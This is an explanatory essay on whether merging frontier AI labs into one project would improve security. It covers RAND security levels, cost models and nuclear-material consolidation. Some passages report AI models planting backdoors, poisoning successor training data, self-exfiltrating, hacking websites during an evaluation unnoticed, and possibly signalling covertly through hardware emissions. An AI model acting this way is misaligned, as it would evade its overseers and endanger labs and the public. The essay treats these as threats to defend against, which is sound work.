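# Securing one AI project versus many

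## What must be protected, from whom, and how well it is protected now

Frontier labs are organisations that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Several compete with one another, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and each guards its own computers, buildings and staff. Some AI policy proposals would replace this arrangement, within one country or alliance, with a single project, meaning one organisation that does all the frontier development there, usually with state backing. Supporters and critics of such a project disagree about the pace of development, the danger of concentrated power and security, among other things. The security dispute is about how hard it would be to steal from or sabotage the single project, compared with several competing labs.

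The case for a single project starts from the intuition that one organisation would pay once for protections that many labs would each have to buy, and that a thief facing many labs could target the least secure one. Judging that case requires some knowledge of what could be stolen, who would try to steal it, and how well the labs protect it today.

### Weights and know-how

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American policy research organisation RAND explains why a thief would want the weights above all. Training a model takes a great deal of computing power, data and research, and RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a US cent per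 thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A thief with the weights avoids nearly all the expense of training, as well as the restrictions and monitoring that the developer imposes on its customers. The thief still needs computers to run the model and a description of its architecture, but RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and perhaps recoverable from them.

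Weights have some properties that help a defender. Those of a frontier model fill terabytes of storage, so an unauthorised copy is easier to notice or block than a stolen document. Few people need to read the raw files, because most work with a model can go through an interface that returns answers without releasing the weights. A lab can therefore keep its weights in a few places and watch those places closely. Commercial use makes weights harder to protect, because customers expect to reach the model online at any hour and a company that serves them cannot keep every copy offline.

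Algorithmic secrets are the techniques and know-how behind a model, including new model designs, ways of cleaning training data, methods for improving a model after its main training run, and tricks that make it cheaper to run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to these secrets. This knowledge exists in code, design documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, often all at once. Some of it is very compact. Experts at the RAND workshop behind the report said that an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party could leak an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The researchers found no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to defend.

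A thief who steals weights gets one working model immediately, while a thief who steals a training method can apply it to every model he builds afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who obtained a year of unpublished methods could reach the same performance with roughly a third of the computing power. (This calculation is illustrative and assumes that he can use every method.) He would still need his own chips, data and engineers, so a criminal gang could do little with a training method except sell it. A state with a strong AI industry would gain from both weights and methods.

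Merging several AI projects into one could reduce the number of places that hold frontier weights. It would do less to contain know-how, because researchers take it with them when they leave, and it might give a single disloyal employee access to the best ideas of several labs.

### Theft and sabotage

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states its security goal in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* as preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. A thief has to read something and take a copy. The owner keeps the original, may never notice the theft, and cannot get the copy back. A saboteur has to change something, for example by corrupting the training data, planting a backdoor (a hidden flaw he can trigger later) in the code, or wrecking the machines.

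RAND's two reports deal almost entirely with theft. The 2024 report omits training data poisoning from its list of attacks because poisoning is unlikely to be part of a plan to steal weights. A lab's grade on RAND's scale therefore measures how well it keeps secrets more than how well it resists sabotage, though carefully controlling who has access to each system helps against both. The number of labs also affects the two risks differently. If there are five comparable labs, a thief who succeeds at any one of them gets a frontier model, but sabotage of one leaves the other four working.

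The threat can also come from the AI models themselves. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describes eight routes by which the company thinks its own models might cause a catastrophe, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The routes include planting backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of later models, and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of the company's control. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a more ordinary version of the problem, in which an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase shows restricted material to an employee who has no right to see it. Any lab that lets AI systems do its research has in effect taken on many new insiders, whether it is a single project or a small company.

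### Five grades of attacker, five levels of protection

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at an AI lab's model weights, in nine categories. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere. They kept a method on the list if they found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for unpublicized cases. The list runs from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, extortion, tampering with suppliers, armed break-ins and military takeover. It also includes distillation, in which someone trains an imitation of a model on its answers without breaking in.

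Strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. An attacker can still steal the weights of a lab with flawless software by bribing an engineer or finding a forgotten copy. Security people therefore consider a lab's whole attack surface, meaning all the people, machines, buildings, software and suppliers through which an attacker could get in.

RAND then sorted attackers into five operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5) and defined five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). The table follows the definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce them.

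| Attacker | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur (OC1) | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | SL1 |
| Professional opportunist (OC2) | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
| Crime syndicate or insider (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Major infrastructure, or legitimate access | SL3 |
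| Leading state, standard operation (OC4) | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | SL4 |
| Most capable states, top priority (OC5) | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

Operations of the size in the fourth row are fairly routine, since the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 of them in a year. They reserve the effort in the last row for a handful of targets. Both rows cover human spying and physical operations as well as hacking.

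RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" all or most of its attackers, but describes SL5 more cautiously, as a system "that could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. SL1 requires little more than modern cloud services and sensible access rules, and SL2 requires industry best practice applied without gaps. SL3 is the first level to cover insiders. It requires a lab to cut the number of people with access to the weights, make even those people work through restrictive interfaces, and put two independent layers of security between an attacker and the weights, so that a single failure does not expose them. SL4 requires four such layers and SL5 requires eight, along with complete network isolation of any weights outside production use. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national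 security community.

The upper half of the scale is less certain than the lower half, because RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the second group is right, neither one project nor many could reach SL5, and concentrating development in one project would improve security less than its supporters hope.

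RAND also estimated how likely each grade of attacker would be to succeed with each method. According to its press release (RAND, 2024), an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a vulnerability in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 percent chance. RAND assumed a target with only the protection of an average technology company, roughly SL1, and counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even when other steps remained. The 80 percent figure is therefore not the chance that such a state would steal a frontier lab's weights. The estimates also describe a single operation, and the chance of at least one success is higher when one attacker tries many times or many attackers each try once.

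States have a further advantage that one-off cost estimates leave out. Finding an unknown flaw in widely used software is expensive, but an intelligence service that has found one can use it in several operations at little extra cost. An attacker's budget may also be becoming a less reliable guide to its strength. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse of the company's models between December 2025 and August 2026, argues that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored groups and individuals. If so, operations that needed a hundred people when RAND drew up its scale may now need fewer.

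For algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same five grades of attacker and drew up a parallel set of levels. They list 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to such secrets, such as coaxing information out of a researcher in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and recruiting former employees. The experts they consulted rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, because these depend on the defender's mistakes, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems, and carelessly handled staff departures. Technical barriers help less here, and the main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that no one person holds all of it. At the upper levels, this makes it hard for researchers to combine ideas across fields, because each field is closed to the others.

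### Where the labs stood in late 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two anonymous sources familiar with the matter. Daily Sabah reported that Reuters could not independently verify the story and that neither company had immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. The anonymous sources would be weak evidence on their own, but a named source made a stronger claim. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the security of both companies, told the *Financial Times* that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser whom RAND consulted for its 2024 report, said that the labs could do a lot more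 and that someone should require them to.

Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of the *Financial Times* story, reports the companies' replies to the newspaper. Anthropic accepted that it must invest more to withstand advanced state threats and called for cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI said that model security was among its main priorities and that it relied on many layers of protection, some of which use AI. Neither company disputed the grade in that account.

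Anthropic had conceded much the same in its August Risk Report. According to the Free Press Journal's summary, the company acknowledged that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and maintained that no leading AI developer had reached the level required. The admission deserves considerable weight, since a company gains little by disclosing its own weakness. It also fits the reported grade, since a lab at SL3 should be able to handle insiders, and one that cannot handle sophisticated insiders falls somewhat short of that level. The claim about other developers is weaker evidence, because Anthropic sees its rivals' defences only from outside and looks better if they fall short too.

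Mowshowitz points to a lapse in monitoring, which every level above SL1 relies on. Models in an Anthropic evaluation had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. The company noticed only during a large review of past runs, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI. The failure involved a test environment, so it isn't direct evidence about the systems that hold weights. But it suggests that a lab can keep extensive records of activity on its machines and still miss an important event for a long time.

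By RAND's table, a grade around SL3 means that the two labs can probably keep out most criminals and some disloyal employees. They cannot count on stopping a year-long, $10 million operation by a hundred state professionals, let alone one with a hundred times the budget. The grade covers only weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues hold that protecting know-how takes extra measures on top of weight security at every level, so a lab at SL3 for its weights may well be lower for its secrets. The reported grades also cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. For anyone who thinks that the worst-protected lab matters most, the other labs' levels are more important, and Anthropic's general remark is a poor substitute for grades of those labs.

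As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed that an outside attacker had stolen a frontier lab's weights, and the press accounts of December 2026 describe exposure but don't report a completed theft. RAND does count at least one leak, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time became permanently available outside its developer's control, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. A successful theft could also have happened already without becoming public. Most state-grade intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

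### The argument for a single project

Labs protect these valuable files at about SL3, and attackers at OC4 and OC5 are interested in them. The security argument for merging the labs starts from this situation and has five premises.

1. **Defence has large fixed costs.** Much of the spending needed to reach a given security level is the same whatever the size of the organisation. Five labs would pay that bill five times, and one project would pay it once or buy better protection for the same total.
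2. **Some protections come only from a state.** RAND's view that SL5 would probably take help from the national security community supports this premise, as does Rosen's remark that the companies would benefit from classified threat assessments.
3. **Competition keeps labs from paying for security.** Isolating systems and restricting staff access can slow research down, as Rosen acknowledges. A lab that accepts the delay alone may lose ground to rivals that do not.
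4. **The least secure lab sets the level for all.** If several labs hold models of similar capability, a thief needs to rob only one of them, and he will choose the easiest.
5. **A single project does not attract enough extra attack to cancel the gain.** Merging the labs puts everything worth stealing in one place, and the argument needs attackers' additional effort to stay within bounds.

Each of the first three premises gives a reason to expect one project to have better defences than a typical lab, so the argument can still hold if one of them fails. The second has a gap, because a state that can protect one project might protect several, and then its help is no reason to merge. The fourth premise compares the single project with the whole group of labs instead of a typical lab. Every version of the argument requires the fifth.

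Suppose, using invented numbers, that thieves have a 10, 10 and 30 percent chance of stealing the model weights of three labs in a given year, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is then 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7), or about 43 percent. A single merged project with a 20 percent chance of losing its weights would be much safer than the three labs together, even though two of the labs were individually better protected. But if the merger led attackers to try harder and that chance rose to 45 percent, the advantage would be gone.

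Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is among the best-known advocates of something close to a single project. His 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* argued that private labs could not withstand a determined foreign intelligence service on their own, and that the United States government would and should take a leading part in building the most powerful systems. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the opposing considerations most directly. It discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Forethought leans against centralisation overall, mainly because it would concentrate power, but calls the effect on security unclear. It thinks a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that attackers would want them more, and it does not know which effect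 would be larger.

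## Which security costs are fixed and which grow with size

If defence has large fixed costs, it has economies of scale, meaning that the cost of protecting each researcher, building or chip falls as an organisation grows. A merger saves more when fixed costs are large relative to the costs that rise with the number of people, buildings and machines.

### A cost function for security

Let s stand for the size of a project, counted in staff, chips or research budget. To reach a given security level, the project pays

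F + v·s

where F is the fixed cost of security and v is the extra cost for each unit of size. If n projects have a combined size of S, they pay nF + vS between them. One project of size S pays F + vS. The merger saves (n − 1)F, because the growing part of the bill comes to the same total however many organisations pay it.

As an invented example, if F is $3 billion, vS is $6 billion and there are five labs, the labs together pay 5 × 3 + 6 = $21 billion. A single project pays 3 + 6 = $9 billion, which saves $12 billion.

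A state that backs a merged project may want it to grow beyond the labs' combined size. At three times that size, the costs that grow with size come to $18 billion and the total to $21 billion, the same as the five labs paid together. In general, merging saves money until the project reaches 1 + (n − 1)F/(vS) times the labs' combined size. The result depends heavily on F, as other invented cases show.

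| Labs | F | vS | Labs' total bill | Single project's bill | Share saved | Growth that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $3 billion | $6 billion | $21 billion | $9 billion | 57% | 3 times |
| 5 | $1 billion | $8 billion | $13 billion | $9 billion | 31% | 1.5 times |
| 5 | $0.3 billion | $8.7 billion | $10.2 billion | $9 billion | 12% | 1.14 times |
| 2 | $3 billion | $6 billion | $12 billion | $9 billion | 25% | 1.5 times |

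Each lab removed saves one fixed cost, F. In the main example F is $3 billion, so going from five labs to two saves $9 billion, and going from two to one saves only $3 billion more. Fixed costs are therefore a better argument for having few projects than for having exactly one.

The fixed cost F also depends on the security level. At SL1 it is small, so a merger saves little. It is probably much larger at SL5, which requires many layers of defence. This premise therefore matters little if labs need only modest protection.

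### Sorting the real costs

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists what a lab would have to buy for SL5. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants frontier labs to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and it concentrates on measures that a lab must plan years ahead. The table divides some of these measures by how their cost is likely to change as a project grows. This division is a matter of judgement and does not come from the draft.

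| Protection | Mostly fixed | Grows with size |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Designing an air-gapped network, with stricter enclaves inside it for the weights | Encryption equipment for each link between sites |
| Software | Auditing one small set of approved programs | Testing and signing the changes that more researchers make |
| Chips | Working with manufacturers on new hardware protections | Inspecting delivered components for tampering |
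| Staff | Designing five grades of access and setting up a vetting office | Interviewing and monitoring each person |
| Buildings | Drawing up a secure design | Building, shielding and guarding each site |
| Training data | Research on how to detect poisoned data | Screening each new batch |

Software auditing is the clearest example of a fixed cost. An auditor who checks a program for flaws does the same work whether it will run on a thousand machines or a million, but five labs that run different programs need five audits. The cost of a red team, skilled attackers whom a lab pays to break in before real enemies do, is also mostly fixed. Once the team has learned one network thoroughly, it can test a larger version with little extra effort.

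A merger would not deliver these savings immediately. Until the new project had moved everyone onto common software, it would have to audit five sets of programs and pay for the migration. Labs can also share some fixed costs without merging, so the F that a merger eliminates is smaller than the F that a lone project would pay. For example, the task force's core staff lead about 100 technical contributors, including security engineers from the frontier labs, so competing companies are already doing part of the design work together. Chip manufacturers can also sell their protections to every customer.

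The simple formula also leaves out the fixed costs of each site. A secure data centre needs a perimeter, controlled entrances and a guard force whether it is half empty or full. If m is the number of sites and f is the fixed cost of each one, the total cost becomes F + f·m + v·s. Suppose five labs have ten sites between them and f is $200 million. A merged project that keeps all ten still pays $2 billion in fixed site costs, and it reduces that amount only if it closes some sites.

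The number of links between sites can grow faster than the number of sites. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers on each connection between secure facilities. If every pair of sites were directly connected, five sites would need ten connections and ten sites would need 45, though a simpler layout would need fewer. The draft also confines each weight enclave to one building and requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. To pool the labs' computers for a single training run, a merged project might therefore have to build one very large facility. The cost of that facility belongs in the discussion of data centres.

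### When the merged project grows

Forethought argues that some of the attack surface, such as security systems, scales with the number of projects, while other parts, such as people and buildings, scale with total size. If a single project becomes much bigger than the labs would have been combined, it could have more attack surface than they would have had.

Suppose that three labs employ 100 people each, and that the government merges them and expands the result to 1,000 staff. The number of networks to defend has fallen from three to one, but the number of people whom a foreign intelligence service might recruit has more than tripled. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a spy in a given year, the chance that at least one does so rises from about 3 percent to about 9.5 percent. (These figures are illustrative and treat each person's choice as independent.)

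An obvious objection is that the comparison unfairly attributes the extra 700 people to the merger. If total resources are held constant, the single project has as many staff as the three labs combined and fewer systems. It also has to check only one set of software libraries instead of three. Under that assumption, its attack surface should normally be smaller.

The right comparison depends on what would have happened without the merger. If the government would have given the same money to three separate labs, they would have hired the same 700 people, and the reply is correct. If the government would pay for a large expansion only inside a project it controlled, merging causes the growth, and leaving it out would understate the risk. Advocates of a single project often want it in order to mobilise more resources, so they cannot always assume that its size would stay the same.

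Even then, total headcount is a crude measure of risk. If only 50 of the 1,000 employees can reach the weights, the illustrative chance that one of those 50 becomes a spy is about 0.5 percent. A large project that strictly limits access could be safer from insiders than a small lab that gives everyone access. Limiting access works less well for algorithmic secrets, because researchers need to know a lot about the methods they are improving.

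Forethought adds that a single project would have more money for security than any one lab, so it could more easily afford a large fixed cost F. But it also says that research breakthroughs could make strong security cheaper, and F would then matter less to everyone.

### How much a firm should spend

The cost function gives the price of a security level but doesn't show whether a lab would find that level worth buying. To answer that question, economists often start from a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland developed in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. The model describes a firm with one set of information to protect. The potential loss, L, is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage from a successful one. If the firm spends nothing more on security, an attack succeeds with probability p, and the expected loss is pL.

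If the firm spends z, the chance of success falls to B(z). The benefit is the expected loss avoided, and the firm wants to maximise

(p − B(z))·L − z

A firm should keep spending until one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. For two broad classes of the function B, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best spending level z never exceeds pL/e, where e is about 2.718, or roughly 37 percent of the expected loss pL. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later exposition, explains that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the result to a much wider range of functions. Without some of the model's conditions, however, the best amount can be as high as the whole expected loss. Maryland Smith (2026), a publication of the university's business school, still presents 37 percent as a practical guide, but it acknowledges that the model is static and recommends that firms update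 the inputs as threats change.

The model has no variable for the size of an organisation. Suppose the chance of a successful attack on a lab that spends z billion dollars on security is B(z) = p/(1 + az), where p is the chance with no spending and a measures how much protection each billion dollars buys. If p = 0.5 and a successful attack causes a loss of L = $8 billion, the lab's expected loss before any spending is $4 billion. If a is 1, the best amount to spend is $1 billion, which lowers the chance of a successful attack to 25 percent. Five such labs spend $5 billion in total.

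Suppose the five labs merge into one project with five times as much to lose as each lab had. If a is still 1, so that a billion dollars protects the large project as well as it protected a small lab, the best amount to spend is about $3.5 billion, and the chance of losing its secrets falls to about 11 percent. The merged project spends less than the five labs combined and is safer than any of them. But if protection costs five times as much for an organisation five times as large, a falls to 0.2, and the project spends $5 billion and has a 25 percent chance of losing its secrets, the same as each lab. All these figures are illustrative. The whole benefit of merging comes from the assumption that a does not depend on size, so citing the Gordon–Loeb model as evidence for economies of scale is circular.

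The model's smooth curves, in which the first dollars do the most good and later ones do less, also fit lump-sum protections badly. An air gap, for example, doesn't isolate a network at all if one outside connection is forgotten. Where security comes as a lump, a lab compares the price with the expected loss it would prevent. In the first worked example, each of five equal labs would pay $4.2 billion, with $3 billion in fixed costs and $1.2 billion in costs that grow with size. A lab that would avoid an expected loss of $3 billion would reasonably refuse. A merged project would avoid five times that loss, or $15 billion, for $9 billion, so it would buy the protection. High fixed costs can thus leave labs less secure as well as poorer. This assumes that the labs' losses add up, which they may not if all five hold much the same secrets.

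Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm should not necessarily concentrate its spending on its most vulnerable information, because it can be very expensive to protect. For an AI lab, this might mean securing the weights first and accepting that some know-how may leak. The calculation covers only the firm's own losses and treats the chance of attack as fixed, so it can't show how competition distorts a lab's choice or how a more valuable target might attract more attackers.

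### Fewer sites for nuclear material

The US nuclear weapons complex provides some of the most useful data on high-level security. Like model weights, plutonium and highly enriched uranium are very valuable in small quantities, and their owner fears determined attackers. According to *Securing U.S. Nuclear Material* (2007), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Department of Energy kept Category I material, the most dangerous grade, at ten sites in eight states and planned to reduce the number to five. The department expected to spend $464 million from 2007 to 2014 on securing and storing Category I and II material at one site, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Keeping plutonium at the Hanford site in Washington State would cost more than $800 million through 2018. GAO thought consolidation could reduce or avoid many of these costs.

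The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, removed nuclear material from Sandia National Laboratories first, according to its *First Phase of Nuclear Material Consolidation Complete* (2008). *Special nuclear material removed from Livermore* (2012), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, reports that NNSA announced it had finished at Livermore on 21 September 2012. NNSA put the resulting saving at about $40 million a year in a statement the Los Alamos Daily Post published as *NNSA Completes Removal of High Security Special Nuclear Material from LLNL*.

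The $464 million forecast averages $58 million a year, so removing the material seems to have saved about 70 percent of the expected cost. ExchangeMonitor's *Livermore Completes De-Inventorying Effort* (2014) lists five sites that received the material, including Los Alamos, which was also supposed to be emptied under the 2007 plan. All five already guarded Category I material, so the extra cost of looking after Livermore's share was presumably modest, as economies of scale would predict. If the $40 million leaves out what the receiving sites spent, the net saving was smaller.

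In 2005 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group, proposed a wider consolidation that it thought would save nearly $3 billion over three years. POGO's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* estimated that Livermore alone would save $375–385 million. If that figure covers the same three years, it is about $125 million a year, three times what NNSA later reported. POGO allowed for costs elsewhere, including $90 million to strengthen a storage site in Nevada and $150 million to prepare one in Idaho.

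POGO's proposal responded to a large increase in required security. From 2008, guards had to be able to repel more than three times as many attackers as before the attacks of 11 September 2001. GAO's *Nuclear Security* describes plans to meet the new standard with an "elite force" modelled on US Special Forces and to cut costs by consolidating material. Ten sites were less of a burden on the department when each needed only ordinary guards. Duplicated defences should likewise become a heavier burden for AI labs as the target moves from SL3 towards SL5.

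Moving material to fewer sites does not by itself make those sites secure. POGO called the Nevada site the country's most secure storage facility, but it failed a mock terrorist attack in 2004 because officials had not strengthened its defences before the shipments arrived. NNSA presented the Livermore saving as money back for taxpayers. A merged AI project would be better protected than the labs only if its backers spent at least part of the saving on security.

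Other figures from the complex show that some costs grow strongly with size. A congressional staff member told the trade magazine ENR that building inside the fence of a Category I facility costs four to six times as much as building outside it. At Y-12, a uranium plant in Tennessee, NNSA finished shrinking the high-security area by about 70 acres in June 2026. NNSA's *The West End Protected Area Reduction Project is Complete* (2026) projects savings of $300–500 million, because workers cleaning up old buildings on that land will no longer need security clearances. An AI project could similarly save money without merging with another project, by keeping as much of its work as possible outside the most secure zone.

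A more basic limit of the comparison with AI labs is that the Department of Energy already owned all ten sites, so closing some of them saved f, the fixed cost of a site. A merger of AI labs would reduce the number of organisations but might leave every data centre open. A closer parallel is the decision to put Y-12 and Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, under a single contractor. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2020) reports that the contractor aimed to save about $2.9 billion over ten years. By the end of fiscal year 2018, NNSA had verified about $515 million in savings, about 80 percent of what the contractor had proposed to save by then. These savings come from running the plants in general, so they show that joint management can save money but not how much of the saving came from security.

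Consolidation was slow even with a single owner. By 2007, a departmental committee had spent nearly two years on the problem and drafted only two of eight plans, partly because nobody was sure who had the authority to approve them. NNSA planned to shrink its footprint within its remaining sites by 2017, but it did not finish the work at Y-12 until 2026.

In 2026 NNSA partly reversed the removal of nuclear material from Livermore. Its *Amended Record of Decision for the Site-Wide Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) raises the security category of the laboratory's plutonium building from III to II so that it can hold more material. The change adds about 245 operational and security staff and increases plutonium shipments from 22 to 40 a year. NNSA said it was short of capacity for plutonium research and needed more experimental data on ageing weapons. The removal had reduced security spending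 but left Livermore with less material to work on, a loss not counted in the annual saving. A single AI project that closed laboratories to save on security could also end up short of research capacity.

### Cloud providers and company surveys

Cloud computing tests the idea in the labs' own industry. *Cloud Computing* (Catteddu and Hogben, 2009), a risk assessment for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, concluded that all kinds of security measures are cheaper at larger scale, so the same investment buys better protection. A provider can filter traffic and repair software flaws for all its customers at once, and can distribute updates quickly because its machines are alike. Fences and entry controls cost less per computer when many computers share a building.

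Catteddu and Hogben also warned that large concentrations of data are more attractive targets. Some roles, such as system administrator, are extremely high-risk because one malicious person in them could do great damage. ENISA later pointed out that an attack through a single software flaw could affect millions of users, and that duplicate data centres would not prevent it. So concentration lowers the cost of each defence but increases the damage when one fails.

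This evidence is weaker than the nuclear figures because it consists mainly of expert judgement. Several experts who contributed to the 2009 assessment worked for companies with cloud businesses, such as Google, Microsoft and IBM. Customers can also get the gain without merging, by sharing one supplier's fixed costs. In guidance for small firms, quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, ENISA says that large providers can offer advanced security "while spreading the associated costs across several customers". Several AI labs might share a supplier in the same way, but they may then have to accept common security settings that they cannot adjust.

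Surveys of firms give indirect evidence of the same effect. ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2* covers 1,350 organisations across the EU. In 2023 their median spending on information security was €1.4 million, and security accounted for 9 percent of their IT investment. About 32 percent of the organisations had difficulty filling security jobs, compared with 59 percent of the small and medium-sized enterprises among them. A small firm may need the same kind of scarce specialist as a large one but be less able to attract one, so expertise can be a fixed requirement that money alone does not meet.

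Euro Security's *European SMEs lag 15% behind large companies in cyber security* (2025) describes a study by the insurance broker and consultancy Marsh McLennan of the security controls firms had in place. Large organisations scored 80 percent on a list of 12 controls, compared with 65 percent for small and medium-sized ones. About 91 percent of the large organisations required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) for remote logins, compared with 75 percent of the smaller ones. This control is fairly cheap, so the gap may be due as much to management attention or regulation as to fixed costs.

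A proper test would check whether large firms spend a smaller share of their budgets than small firms to reach the same level of protection. An average of 9 percent of IT budgets across all firms can't show this, and neither can a list of controls without their prices. ENISA's next survey, *NIS Investments 2025* (2025), had 1,080 respondents, 83 percent of them from large enterprises. Security's share of IT budgets was again 9 percent, and GIT Sicherheit (2025) reports that firms were putting more of that money into technology and outside services than into their own security teams. A firm that buys outside services pays part of the supplier's fixed costs.

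Frontier labs also differ from the small firms in these surveys. They can already afford security departments, good software and specialist staff, so they have probably achieved most of the economies of scale available at the lower security levels. A merger could still save them money, but mostly at the upper levels, where the nuclear sites are a better guide to costs than the average European company.

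## Isolated computing clusters and hardened buildings

The savings still available to frontier labs are mainly at the upper security levels, which require special buildings, networks and chips. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights, judged in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top-priority state operation.

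Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard (version 0.1, March 2026) describes what such a site would need. They mainly consider a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a lab to get more value from using its models internally than from selling access to them, so it could accept more isolation than a company that depends on customers.

### From the outer network to the chip

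The outermost protection is an air gap around the whole network on which the lab develops, trains and uses its most sensitive models. It stops remote attacks, such as guessing passwords over the internet or exploiting an unpatched server. It also removes the easiest way to send stolen files out. The network can still cover several sites connected by encrypted links.

This network contains smaller isolated networks, called weight enclaves, for the machines that have direct access to the weights. An enclave runs only programs that the lab has tested, approved and cryptographically signed. An attacker who has taken over a researcher's workstation elsewhere on the network therefore can't simply run his own program in the enclave. Untested code, including experiments that AI models write, has to run on confined machines outside the enclave.

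Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how much data can leave per second. This limit is meant for the case in which all other defenses have failed and an attacker is copying the weights unnoticed. It slows the copying so much that the attacker may not finish while the model is still worth stealing.

The buildings follow ICD 705, the US standard for the secure rooms in which intelligence staff handle their most sensitive documents. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed enclosure, usually without windows, to guard against break-ins, eavesdropping and observation from outside. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an employee. Motion sensors cover the interior, and guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or fifteen if it is in approved containers. Phones, cameras and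 wireless equipment must stay outside.

Working electronics give off radio waves and cause small fluctuations in the power supply, and a skilled listener nearby can sometimes reconstruct data from them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require radio shielding around the secure area and separate conditioning of its power supply. Computer racks in the weight enclaves need a second shield that weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The shielding is also meant to guard against the AI itself, since an advanced model might vary its hardware's emissions to communicate covertly with someone outside.

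The last group of protections is in the AI chips. A suitable chip would receive encrypted data, decrypt it only internally, and encrypt it again before the surrounding computer could read it. This would protect the weights from an attacker who controls the server. Encrypting the traffic between chips stops an attacker from reading it by tapping the cables. Tamper protection, perhaps by erasing the data inside a chip when someone opens it, stops an attacker from reading that data. The chip must also block unsigned code. An attacker could still leak data by running permitted operations in a particular sequence, so the chip or its software must control sequences as well as single operations.

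Ordinary data-centre standards cover much less of this. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank FAI, compares widely used standards with the needs of a cluster that trains frontier models. Most of the standards were written for data centres where the important traffic enters or leaves the building and a defender can inspect it at that point. In a training cluster, enormous amounts of data move between the machines inside, often too fast for the usual monitoring tools. The standards also give little guidance on checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model that a lab saves in case a run crashes, although a thief can steal a checkpoint like any other copy of the weights. Few of them require adequate control of emissions outside classified sites.

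According to FAI, labs must therefore either treat an AI cluster as a normal data centre or improvise their own rules. FAI proposes adapting existing government standards to AI, as Thiergart and colleagues have done. Any number of labs can then use the adapted standards.

### How much a bandwidth cap protects

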